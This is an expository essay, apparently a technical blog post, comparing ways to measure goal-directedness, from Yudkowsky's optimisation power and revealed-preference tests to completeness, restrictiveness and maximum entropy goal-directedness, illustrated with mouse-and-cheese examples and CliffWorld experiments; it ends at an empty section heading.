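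*Measuring Optimization Power* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure that takes difficulty into account. The observer counts the possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, then divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The smaller this share, the less likely the agent was to do so well by accident. Optimisation power, in bits, is log₂ of one over the share. Opening the safe scores about 20 bits, and staying out of the corner scores about 0.01. The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, so rescaling or shifting the utility function doesn't change it.

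If the observer also has a utility function and knows what each policy leads to, Yudkowsky suggests applying the same idea to plans, by asking how improbably high the expected utility of the agent's plan is. The mouse has four deterministic policies: always go towards the cheese, always go away from it, always go left, or always go right. With +1 for cheese and −1 for none, their expected utilities are 1, −1, 0 and 0. If the mouse always finds the cheese, only one of the four policies does at least as well, so its optimisation power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it finds the cheese 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.6, but still only one policy does at least as well, so it also gets 2 bits, as would a mouse that found the cheese 51% of the time. A mouse that flips a coin has an expected utility of 0, which three of the four policies match or beat, so it gets 0.42 bits even though it chooses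 at random.

Also counting random policies would give these mice different scores. A policy is then a pair of probabilities of going towards the cheese, when it is on the left and when it is on the right. If all pairs count equally, 8% of policies do at least as well as the 80% mouse, so it gets 3.6 bits. But the coin-flipping mouse now gets 1 bit, and the perfect mouse gets infinitely many, because only one of the infinitely many policies does as well.

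Optimisation power also depends on how finely the observer divides up the situations. If the observer notes whether the cheese is cheddar or brie, there are four situations and 16 deterministic policies. Only one of these does as well as the 80% mouse, so the mouse's optimisation power rises from 2 bits to 4 although its behaviour is the same. The log score of "it wants cheese" is still 0.28 bits per move better than a coin flip's. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that optimisation power seems to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else.

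Another commenter compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose we know that any optimiser in some domain would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. The observer should instead compare how probable the actual outcome is with and without an agent aiming at it.

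This objection seems right to me as a matter of statistics, and it also makes clear how optimisation power relates to prediction.

An observer could predict that the outcome will be in the best thousandth of outcomes, and assign equal probability to every outcome in that group. If the outcome is in that group, the prediction's log score beats that of uniform random choice by log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Measuring optimisation power gives the same number of bits, but the group is defined only after the outcome is known. Vanessa Kosoy has since generalised the measure and combined it with a penalty for complexity.

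### Revealed preference and random shoppers

Economists have dealt with easy goals for decades, because they infer preferences from purchases, and many patterns of purchases are consistent with some preference. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) surveys this method, called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, they must like the first more, provided they could always have found something worth buying with the money left over.

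The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions between purchases. If a chain of purchases reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, in a result that Hal Varian restated in terms of GARP in 1982, that a finite record of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some utility function explains it. (The theorem excludes functions that are indifferent between everything, since those would explain any record.)

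The theorem also shows how to build the function. Let *pₜ* be the list of prices at purchase *t*, and let *xₜ* be the basket bought. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers *Uₜ* and positive numbers *λₜ* such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

*Uₛ* ≤ *Uₜ* + *λₜ pₜ*·(*xₛ* − *xₜ*).

Here *Uₜ* is the utility of basket *t*, and *λₜ* is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. The function

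*U*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all *t*, of *Uₜ* + *λₜ pₜ*·(*x* − *xₜ*)

then explains every purchase. This function is continuous, always rises with more goods and never has increasing returns along a line between two baskets. So if any suitable utility function fits a finite record, a well-behaved one does too, and the record can't tell them apart.

Suppose a cheese costs 1 and a loaf costs 2 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. A shopper with 10 to spend each week buys 2 cheeses and 4 loaves in the first week, then 4 cheeses and 2 loaves in the second. This record fails because each basket would have cost only 8 in the week when the shopper chose the other, which implies that each is better than the other. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. This shopper's index is 0.8 because the contradiction disappears if the observer disregards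 savings of up to 20% of the budget.

Passing the test may not mean much, though, because a shopper who buys at random can often pass it too. Suppose the prices are the same and the shopper spends a random share of the 10 on cheese each week and the rest on bread, with every share equally likely. Their choices contradict each other only if they spend less than a third of the money on the cheaper good in both weeks. That happens one time in nine, so a utility function fits the random purchases perfectly eight times in nine.

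Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that economists simulate buyers who choose at random from the same budgets and report the share that fail the test. This share is the test's power against random choice, and it is 11% in this example. If prices had stayed the same and the budget had doubled in the second week, the power would have been zero, because the second basket would never have been affordable in the first week and no contradiction could arise.

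### Selten's index

Reinhard Selten's 1991 index is the hit rate, the share of observations that a theory gets right, minus the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. In the shopping example, utility maximisation allows eight ninths of the possible outcomes. If 95% of real shoppers pass, the index is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 85% pass, it is −0.04, and the theory has done worse than it would on shoppers who chose at random.

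Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, apply this index to real purchases. The data come from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, according to their 2010 working paper. They write that when data pass a revealed preference test, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or almost any data would have passed. They conclude that accounting for how demanding the test is can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs.

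For the mouse, the prediction "it goes towards the cheese" allows one of two possible moves and is right 80% of the time, so its index is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Total indifference allows both moves and is always right, so its index is 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the share of outcomes allowed is a simple way to prevent utility functions that fit everything from scoring well.

Dividing the hit rate by the share of outcomes allowed would work badly. A theory that allows one outcome in a thousand and is right 1% of the time would get a ratio of 10, while the cheese hypothesis would get 1.6. Subtracting the share from the hit rate gives them 0.009 and 0.3. But subtraction makes the index insensitive to further precision once a theory is fairly precise. A theory that is always right gets 0.9 if it allows a tenth of the outcomes and 0.999999 if it allows a millionth, while its log score improves by 3.3 and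 19.9 bits respectively.

### Baselines other than random choice

Random choice is a weak baseline. If a mouse always goes left, the hypothesis that it wants to be on the left has a Selten index of 0.5 and gains 1 bit per move over a coin flip. But "it always goes left" predicts the same moves without mentioning a goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, which can be described without saying that it wants to land heads. He therefore adds the condition that an observer should treat something as an optimiser only if there is no better description that doesn't mention optimisation.

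One way to apply this condition is to use the agent's overall action frequencies as the baseline. No utility function can then improve on the baseline for the mouse that always goes left. The cheese-seeking mouse goes left half the time, so its baseline is still a coin flip, and "it wants cheese" still gains 0.28 bits per move. However, "it moves to whichever side has the cheese with probability 0.8" is also a goal-free description, and no utility function can predict the mouse better than that. For a utility function to beat the baseline, the observer must restrict which goal-free descriptions can serve as the baseline, by their length or by the information they can use.

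Another possible baseline is what would have happened without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares measures using a default distribution over outcomes, which represents what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action. If the default is a mouse that stays put and gets no cheese, even a mouse that moves at random looks good at getting cheese, since it gets some half the time. MacDermott and colleagues' uniform baseline would give the random mouse no credit.

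### Completeness

The observer cannot judge whether a score is good from a floor alone. As Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, being right 55% of the time is impressive for predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise, but terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth. The two tasks differ in how much anyone could predict from the available information.

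They therefore define a model's completeness as

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The model's error is the error of its best-fitting version. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded features of each situation. A completeness of 0 means the model predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means no model could predict better from the same features.

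The hypothesis "it wants cheese", with a fitted planner, beats the coin by only 0.278 bits per move on the log score. But no hypothesis using only the position of the cheese could do better, so its completeness is 100%.

The lowest achievable error is easy to find when the policy is known. For real data, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate it using a lookup table that records, for each situation, the single prediction that best fits the responses seen so far. They fit the table and the models on nine tenths of the data and test them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth has been used for testing. Testing on held-out data avoids the upward bias that comes from fitting and scoring a prediction on the same data. The method needs many observations of each situation, so it works better for a mouse choosing between two sides than for one exploring a large maze.

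They applied this completeness measure to 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students in Zurich. For each lottery, the students gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to it. The mean squared error was 103.81 for the baseline, which predicted the lottery's average payout, and 65.58 for the lookup table. A model with a utility function for money and no other psychology reached 99.67, which made it 11% complete. Cumulative prospect theory, which also lets people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, reached 67.38 and was 95% complete. In the terms used here, the largest improvement came from changing the planner. The 11% may be too low, because the formula for the utility-only model predicts the lottery's expected utility when it should predict the sum of money that has that utility.

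In a second test, people played games with three actions per player for the first time. A model of how many steps ahead players reason was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% on another. The lookup table was also wrong less often on the second set, 34% of the time compared with 41%, so the model's completeness was almost the same on both, at 68% and 67%. Its completeness reached 97% on games where one action was a much better reply to a random opponent than the others.

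In the third test, people tried to imitate eight flips of a fair coin. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven in 21,975 of these sequences. The better of two published models reduced the mean squared error only from 0.25 to 0.2492. The lookup table reduced it to 0.2441, so the model made 14% of the achievable improvement. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) published the final version of this work as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*.

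Completeness depends on what the observer records. Suppose the mouse is hungry on 60% of trials and then always goes to the cheese, but flips a coin when it isn't hungry. Overall it still finds the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who also records hunger could reduce the error to 0.4 bits per move, which raises the achievable gain from 0.278 to 0.6. The completeness of "it wants cheese, and errs one time in five" then drops from 100% to 46%, although neither the mouse nor the hypothesis has changed. A score of 100% therefore shows only that the recorded features don't predict the rest of the behaviour, which may not be random.

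The formula also uses the model's best-fitting parameters, which the observer may not know beforehand. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to theories that come with a distribution over their parameters, and a theory scores lower if many of its parameter values fit badly. For example, an observer might say that the mouse wants cheese and finds it with some probability between 0.5 and 1, with all values in that range equally likely. Averaging the log error over those values gives 0.84 bits per move, which makes the hypothesis 57% complete.

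### Restrictiveness

A model can have high completeness because it has found a real pattern or because it would have fitted any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish these cases by fitting the model to randomly generated data. The analyst decides which data sets are conceivable, for instance those in which people prefer more money to less, then draws some at random, fits the model to each, and compares its errors with those of a baseline. This comparison gives the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model fits every conceivable data set perfectly and 1 if it fits them no better than the baseline.

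Selten's index also measures how much a theory rules out, but it counts only exact fits. In the published version, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show why this matters with an example that has an outcome between 0 and 1 in each of two situations, so that a data set is a point in a square. One model requires the second outcome to be higher than the first, which allows half of the square. Another allows every other cell of a fine checkerboard, which is also half. Selten's index gives both models the same score, even though every point in the square is close to an allowed cell of the checkerboard. Measured by average distance, restrictiveness is about 0.30 for the first model and about 0.02 for the checkerboard.

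The same calculation works for the mouse. Suppose all pairs of probabilities of going towards the cheese, one for each side, are equally conceivable, and error is measured by squared distance. A Boltzmann planner with a utility function for cheese then has a restrictiveness of 0.5, because it requires the two probabilities to be equal. If the observer also forbids negative values of β, so that a mouse that wants cheese can't systematically avoid it, restrictiveness rises to 0.75. The hypothesis still fits the 80% mouse perfectly, so the added restriction makes the fit more informative without lowering completeness.

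The 2020 draft reports both measures for several models. The lottery figures use 25 lotteries with gains only, and the game figures use 466 games with three actions per player. The last column is completeness on the real data minus average completeness on the invented data, a difference closely related to Selten's index.

| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: utility function for money only | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
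| Lotteries: distorted probabilities only | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Lotteries: prospect theory, with both | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Games: several steps of reasoning, no noise | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Games: one step of reasoning, with noise | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Games: several steps of reasoning, with noise | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Prospect theory's 95% completeness is less impressive than it first seemed, because the theory is also 71% complete, on average, on random valuations that only respect a preference for more money. Counting parameters would not have revealed this flexibility, since the theory has only three. The utility function for money does no better on real people than on random data, subject to the same doubt about its formula. The best model of games is a Boltzmann planner with a single noise parameter. It takes each action's utility to be its average payoff against an opponent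 who plays at random. It is as complete as the more elaborate model. This suggests that people mostly don't think about their opponent's reasoning when they first meet a game.

Some of these figures depend on details of the method. The draft averages the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's over the invented data sets, while the published version averages the errors before dividing. In the published version, the two noisy models of games are almost equally restrictive, so the draft's gap between 0.93 and 0.82 is weak evidence of a real difference. Restrictiveness also depends on which data are treated as conceivable. Prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 under slightly different distributions over the invented valuations, and rose to 0.50 when it was tested on lotteries with three outcomes.

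*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that the trade-off between completeness and restrictiveness is inherent. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang recommend discarding any model that another beats on both measures, but they regard the choice among the rest as partly a matter of taste. In the table, that rule eliminates the noiseless model of games, but it doesn't settle the choice between prospect theory and the version with only distorted probabilities, which is 4 points less complete and 20 points more restrictive.

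## Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a complete measure

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024, combines a Boltzmann planner, the log score and a uniform random baseline. The observer proposes a utility function, finds the noisy optimiser of that function that best predicts the agent, and reports how much better that optimiser predicts the agent than random guessing does. The definition covers sequences of decisions as well as single ones, and extends to cases where the observer doesn't know the utility function.

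### The causal model

The observer starts with a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. The mouse needs three variables: the side the cheese is on (*S*), the direction the mouse takes (*D*) and whether it gets the cheese (*T*). *S* points to *D* and *T*, and *D* points to *T*, so the joint probability is

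P(*S*, *D*, *T*) = P(*S*) · P(*D* | *S*) · P(*T* | *S*, *D*).

The first factor is ½ for each side, the second is the mouse's policy, and the third is 1 or 0, because the mouse gets the cheese exactly when it goes to the side with the cheese. Since the arrows are causal, the observer can also work out what would happen if someone forced the mouse to go left, by replacing the second factor and keeping the others.

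This network contains no goals. The observer hypothesises one by labelling *D* as a decision and adding a utility variable that depends on *T*. An earlier proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which inspired MEG, defines an agent as a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. Their definition gives a yes-or-no answer and requires the observer to label some variables as mechanisms beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues point out that whether essentially the same mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the variables are labelled this way. MEG gives a number instead and doesn't require mechanism labels.

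### The formula

To allow for agents that pursue a goal badly, MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility that some policy could attain. If the mouse's utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it, these values range from −1 to +1. For each value *u*, they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it, and these policies form the maximum entropy policy set. For a single decision, the policies have the Boltzmann form, with one β for each *u*. Under the policy for *u*, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability (1 + *u*)/2, whichever side the cheese is on.

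The MEG of a policy π with respect to a utility function *U* is then

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log₂ π′(*D* | what the agent observes) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ],

where the maximum is over all policies π′ in the set, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, *n* is the number of actions available at each, and the expectation is over what the agent actually does.

For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting π′ is the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 2, so MEG is again 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats with natural logarithms. The paper labels this policy with the probability 0.8, but by the paper's own definition the label should be the expected utility, 0.6. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best β is infinite, the log score is 0 and MEG is 1 bit.

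Because the observer fits β to the mouse, misjudging how reliably it finds the cheese can't lower the score of "it wants cheese".

The best-fitting policy always has the same expected utility as the agent, and its log score is minus its own entropy. For single decisions, and for the sequences of decisions discussed below, MEG therefore equals the entropy of random choice minus the highest entropy that any policy could have with the agent's expected utility. The agent's behaviour affects the score only through how much utility it attains. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, has an expected utility of 0.6, so its MEG is 0.278 bits, the same as before. An observer who knew the mouse's policy could predict its choices better than a coin flip by 0.51 bits. The other 0.24 bits come from its bias to the left,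 which wanting cheese doesn't explain. So although MEG is defined in terms of prediction, it effectively converts attained utility into bits, according to how much randomness an agent must give up to attain it.

### Its relation to inverse reinforcement learning

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer lists some features, such as getting cheese or ending up on the left, and measures how often each occurs. Among policies that reproduce those frequencies, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy. The calculation gives each feature a multiplier, which the observer interprets as the feature's weight in a utility function.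 For the 80% mouse, the weight on getting cheese is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and the weight on being on the left is zero.

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it could observe when it made them. Ordinary entropy over whole histories also counts randomness in the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer explain. Suppose the mouse can enter a quiet corridor or step on a wheel that throws it onto one of eight squares at random. If the mouse has no preferences, maximising causal entropy predicts that it chooses each option half the time, while maximising ordinary entropy predicts that it chooses the wheel eight times in nine.

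Gleave and Toyer also justify using maximum entropy predictions with the log score. These predictions have the smallest expected loss if an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts.

Ziebart's method finds a goal, which must be a weighted sum of the listed features. MEG takes any utility function, linear or not, and measures how far the agent can be seen as optimising it. Researchers often put a non-linear utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, but MacDermott and colleagues object that this has no formal justification, and the resulting score changes when every utility is doubled. However, if the observer allows every weighted sum of some list of features, the weights that maximise MEG are the ones Ziebart's method finds, and MEG measures how much better they predict the agent than random choice does.

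### What follows from the definition

Scale invariance has a short proof. If a policy has the highest entropy among those with expected utility *u* on *U*, it also has the highest entropy among those with expected utility *au* + *b* on *aU* + *b*. Both utility functions therefore have the same maximum entropy policy set, and every agent gets the same score on both. The proof holds for any nonzero *a*, including negative ones, so always fleeing the cheese scores as high as always reaching it.

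MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that never reaching the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always reaching it. Their signed variant multiplies the score by −1 if the agent's expected utility is below that of random choice, so the fleeing mouse gets −1 bit. The unsigned score is enough for judging whether a system is steering some variable at all, but predicting which way it will steer requires the sign.

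The score can't be negative, because uniform random choice always belongs to the maximum entropy policy set. It can't exceed the sum of log₂ *n* over the agent's decisions, because no log score is above zero. A random agent scores zero, but so do some agents that aren't random. For example, a mouse that always goes left scores zero on cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time.

An agent reaches the upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. When several policies are optimal, the score is lower. Suppose the cheese lies three squares to the right and three up on an open grid, and the mouse makes six moves, each in one of four directions. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 20 end at the cheese. A mouse that always gets there scores log₂(4096/20), or about 7.7 bits out of a possible 12. This score is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, applied to sequences of moves.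 Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, since the perfect mouse with one choice gets only 1 bit.

If the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility, MEG is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the only policy in the set is the one with the highest entropy, which is uniform random choice. Its predictions are the same as the baseline's, so they can't score higher.

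### When the observer doesn't know the utility function

An observer may suspect that an agent has a goal without knowing what it is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. They define an agent's MEG in such cases as the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. One natural class is all the functions of some target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three such functions, which correspond to liking cheese, disliking it and not caring. The unsigned measure gives liking and disliking the same score.

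The targets can include things the agent doesn't control. Suppose a light comes on at the left or right with equal chance, and a trained mouse always goes to the lit side. The mouse scores zero on any utility function of where it ends up alone, since it ends up on each side half the time. If the light's position is also a target, the mouse scores 1 bit. For the same reason, the targets for an agent that follows instructions have to include the instructions.

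This definition also implies that an agent's MEG for an intermediate outcome is at least as high as its MEG for any later outcome that its decisions affect only through the intermediate one. Suppose the mouse's direction affects its fullness only through whether it eats the cheese, and that it ends up full 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Any utility function for fullness, say 1 for full and 0 for hungry, can be converted into one for the cheese by giving each intermediate outcome the expected utility of what follows, here 0.9 for cheese and 0.1 for no cheese. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both have the same maximum entropy policies and predict the mouse equally well. The mouse's MEG for the cheese is therefore at least as high as its MEG for fullness, and may be higher if another utility function for the cheese predicts the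 mouse better.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate outcome a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent behaves as if it wanted that outcome for its own sake. An agent aiming at something next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, if it can influence next week only through tomorrow's variables. An observer therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal.

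The theorem fails if the agent wants different intermediate outcomes in different circumstances. If half the cheese is poisoned and the mouse can smell the poison, a mouse that wants to stay healthy will eat only the good cheese. It gets cheese half the time, so it scores zero on a utility function for cheese, but it scores 1 bit on a utility function for health that gives +1 for good cheese, −1 for poisoned cheese and 0 for none.

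### How to compute it

MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the whole current situation and its action determines the probabilities of the next one. They prove that each attainable expected utility in this setting has exactly one maximum entropy policy. The soft value iteration algorithm finds this policy for a given β by working backwards from the last decision.

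Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. At the last decision, *Q* is the expected utility of the action. At each earlier decision,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ utility now + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β·*Q*(*s*′, *b*)) ],

where *s*′ is the next situation and the sum runs over the actions *b* available there. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·*Q*).

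For example, suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a five-square corridor with cheese at the right end. It makes two moves and gets +1 if it ends on the cheese and −1 otherwise. Take β = ln 2.

- If its first move is right, its second leads to +1 or −1. The soft value of that position is (1/β) ln(2 + ½) = 1.32.
- If its first move is left, both second moves lead to −1, and the soft value is (1/β) ln(½ + ½) = 0. This is higher than −1 because a soft value is expected utility plus entropy divided by β, so it gives credit for freedom of choice.

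The policy goes right first with probability 2.5/3.5 = 0.71. If it does, it goes right again with probability 0.8, so it reaches the cheese 57% of the time.

The observer then adjusts β. The slope of the log score with respect to β, in nats, is the agent's expected utility minus the model's. If the real mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.6, while the model's is 0.14, so β should go up. The log score is concave in β, so small steps in the direction of the slope lead to the best value. Here the best β is 1.24, and the mouse's MEG is 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. With a perfect agent, β rises without limit and the score approaches its true value without reaching it, but it gets close quickly. For the perfect mouse with one choice to make, β = 3 already gives 0.996 bits.

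When the utility function is unknown, the observer can represent it with an adjustable model, such as a neural network, and search for the model parameters and β that give the highest score. The search may not find the best function, because the score may have several peaks. The true maximum is at least as high as the score of any function the search finds, so that score is a lower bound on MEG. If the observer also has to estimate the soft values from sampled runs, the score is only approximately a lower bound, because sampling error can make it too high or too low.

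### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 on the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility score, they represented a utility function over squares with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units, and averaged the results of several runs.

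The first experiment measured epsilon-greedy policies for nine values of ε. The scores below are in bits, and the published figures, in nats, are in brackets.

| ε | True reward function | Fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 (2.4) | 37.7 (26.1) |
| 0.3 | 1.4 (0.95) | 15.9 (11.0) |
| 0.5 | 0.29 (0.20) | 4.2 (2.9) |
| 0.7 | 0.004 (0.003) | 0.14 (0.10) |
| 0.9 | 0.012 (0.008) | 0.13 (0.091) |

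Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. The gap between the columns is more surprising, because at ε = 0.1 the agent takes the best action for the true reward more than nine times in ten, yet some other utility function predicts it far better than the true one. The likely cause is that a Boltzmann planner predicts that slips with large penalties are rare, while an epsilon-greedy agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Allowing for these slips requires a low β, but the model then predicts little else about the agent. A fitted utility function can avoid the problem by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. In this case, the function with the highest MEG is a poor guide to what the agent was optimising.

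In the second experiment, the policy was always optimal and the goal region varied from one to four squares, running along the top row and down the last column.

| Squares in goal region | True reward function | Fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 (37.8) | 49.5 (34.3) |
| 2 | 30.9 (21.4) | 46.3 (32.1) |
| 3 | 24.2 (16.8) | 48.5 (33.6) |
| 4 | 27.3 (18.9) | 51.1 (35.4) |

An easier goal generally lowers the score for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a reward function, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The other score stays high because the optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, and so does just as well on a utility function that rewards only those squares. Fewer policies do well on this narrower function, so doing well on it is stronger evidence.

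Two of the scores don't fit the simple account. First, the score for the true reward rises again between three goal squares and four. The paper doesn't discuss this rise, but it may happen because MEG for a perfectly optimal agent depends on how much choice there is among exactly optimal policies, and an extra goal square can reduce that choice by making one route strictly better than another. Second, with one goal square, the fitted utility function scores lower than the true one. The true maximum can't be lower if the network can represent the true reward, so the search, which gives only a lower bound on that maximum, probably missed the best function.

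### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test MEG with four variations on the mouse example. The first has no cheese, so every strategy is optimal and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

This is a fair objection to the informal idea that an agent has a goal if its behaviour fits optimising that goal. It fails against the formula, which gives zero to every mouse in the empty grid because none of them can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But zero means no improvement on random guessing, so none of the behaviours is evidence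 for the goal. MEG does have a different limitation, since it can't detect a goal that the agent has no chance of affecting. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid may well want cheese, and it also gets zero.

In the second case, a stone replaces the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence property may already deal with this case, and it does if staying put is the stone's only option. But if the observer lists "left", "right" and "stay" as possible actions, the stone gets a positive score. It always stays, so it never gets the cheese, which is the worst possible result. The highest-entropy policy that never gets the cheese chooses evenly between staying and moving away, so the stone scores log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits for avoiding cheese. With the same three options, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.66 bits. The signed variant makes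 the stone's score negative, but to get zero, the observer has to leave out actions that the stone could never take.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the zero-influence property applies, because the mouse's choices can lead to different states with the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues state the property in terms of arrows in the diagram, and here an arrow may well run from the mouse's decision to the variables that its utility depends on. But their proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. That is true of the black hole, so the mouse scores zero for ending up in it. The objection succeeds only if the observer also counts the route as a target, since a mouse that always goes left then scores 1 bit for going left. That problem comes from the choice of variables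 and affects MEG in general.

In the last case, two mice each smell the cheese, see the other's decision and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop and its probabilities no longer factorise. The zero-influence property doesn't help, because both mice can affect the outcome. But the loop comes partly from how the case is described. If the mice move simultaneously, neither can see the other's move before choosing. If each sees the other's previous move, the observer can draw a separate variable for each time step, which removes the loop.

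The observer can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment and compute MEG as usual. The first mouse's score will therefore depend on the second mouse's policy. If the second mouse always reaches the cheese first, the first mouse gets none whatever it does, so it scores zero even if it runs to the right side every time. Without the second mouse, the same behavior would score 1 bit.

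A problem remains when the second mouse changes its policy in response to the first one's. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that walks away from the cheese, which could be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. Because the second mouse adapts, an observer has no fixed environment in which to compare the first mouse's policies. The observer would need game theory to predict how the second mouse would adapt, and the computation required by the standard methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This can be avoided in very large groups where each agent responds only to the population as a whole. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends Ziebart's method to that setting, but it infers a reward function and doesn't measure goal-directedness.

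From these and other cases, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would accept part of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But once an observer has chosen a model, how well it fits is still a fact about the system. The empty grid and the black hole do little to support the broader conclusion, because they score zero under any reasonable model, but the stone and the rival mice support it better.

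### Running policies, and what came after

To compute MEG, the observer has to know what other policies would have achieved, as well as what the agent did, because those outcomes determine the maximum entropy policies. A video of a mouse that always walks to the cheese doesn't show whether it would also have found cheese by walking the other way. In a Markov decision process, the observer must be able to run different policies in the environment and record what happens, but doesn't need an explicit causal model and so needn't worry about hidden common causes. Running different policies is easy in a simulated grid but much harder with an animal in the wild or a program that deals with the public.

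Computing time is another limit. Each adjustment of β requires a new round of soft value iteration over every situation and action. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but adding ten yes-or-no features would multiply the number of situations by 1,024. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large settings, and they present their experiments as preliminary.

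They hoped to apply MEG to neural networks next, using utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. Later research on language models has mostly used other methods. Everitt and colleagues, who include one of MEG's creators, test a model's abilities separately, which avoids fitting a noisy planner. Their score can be negative, so a mouse that could always find the cheese but always flees it would get −1. Arghal and colleagues cite MEG in their study of a model moving through grids, but they measure how often its moves were optimal, how random its choices were and how far they diverged from an optimal policy. They doubt that inverse reinforcement learning's assumptions about behaviour and reward hold for agents built on language models.

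Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against using hidden states, because the classifiers were given only raw weights, and networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Hidden states record what a network does with a particular input and may reveal a goal that is hard to find in the weights.

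## Why some utility function fits any behaviour

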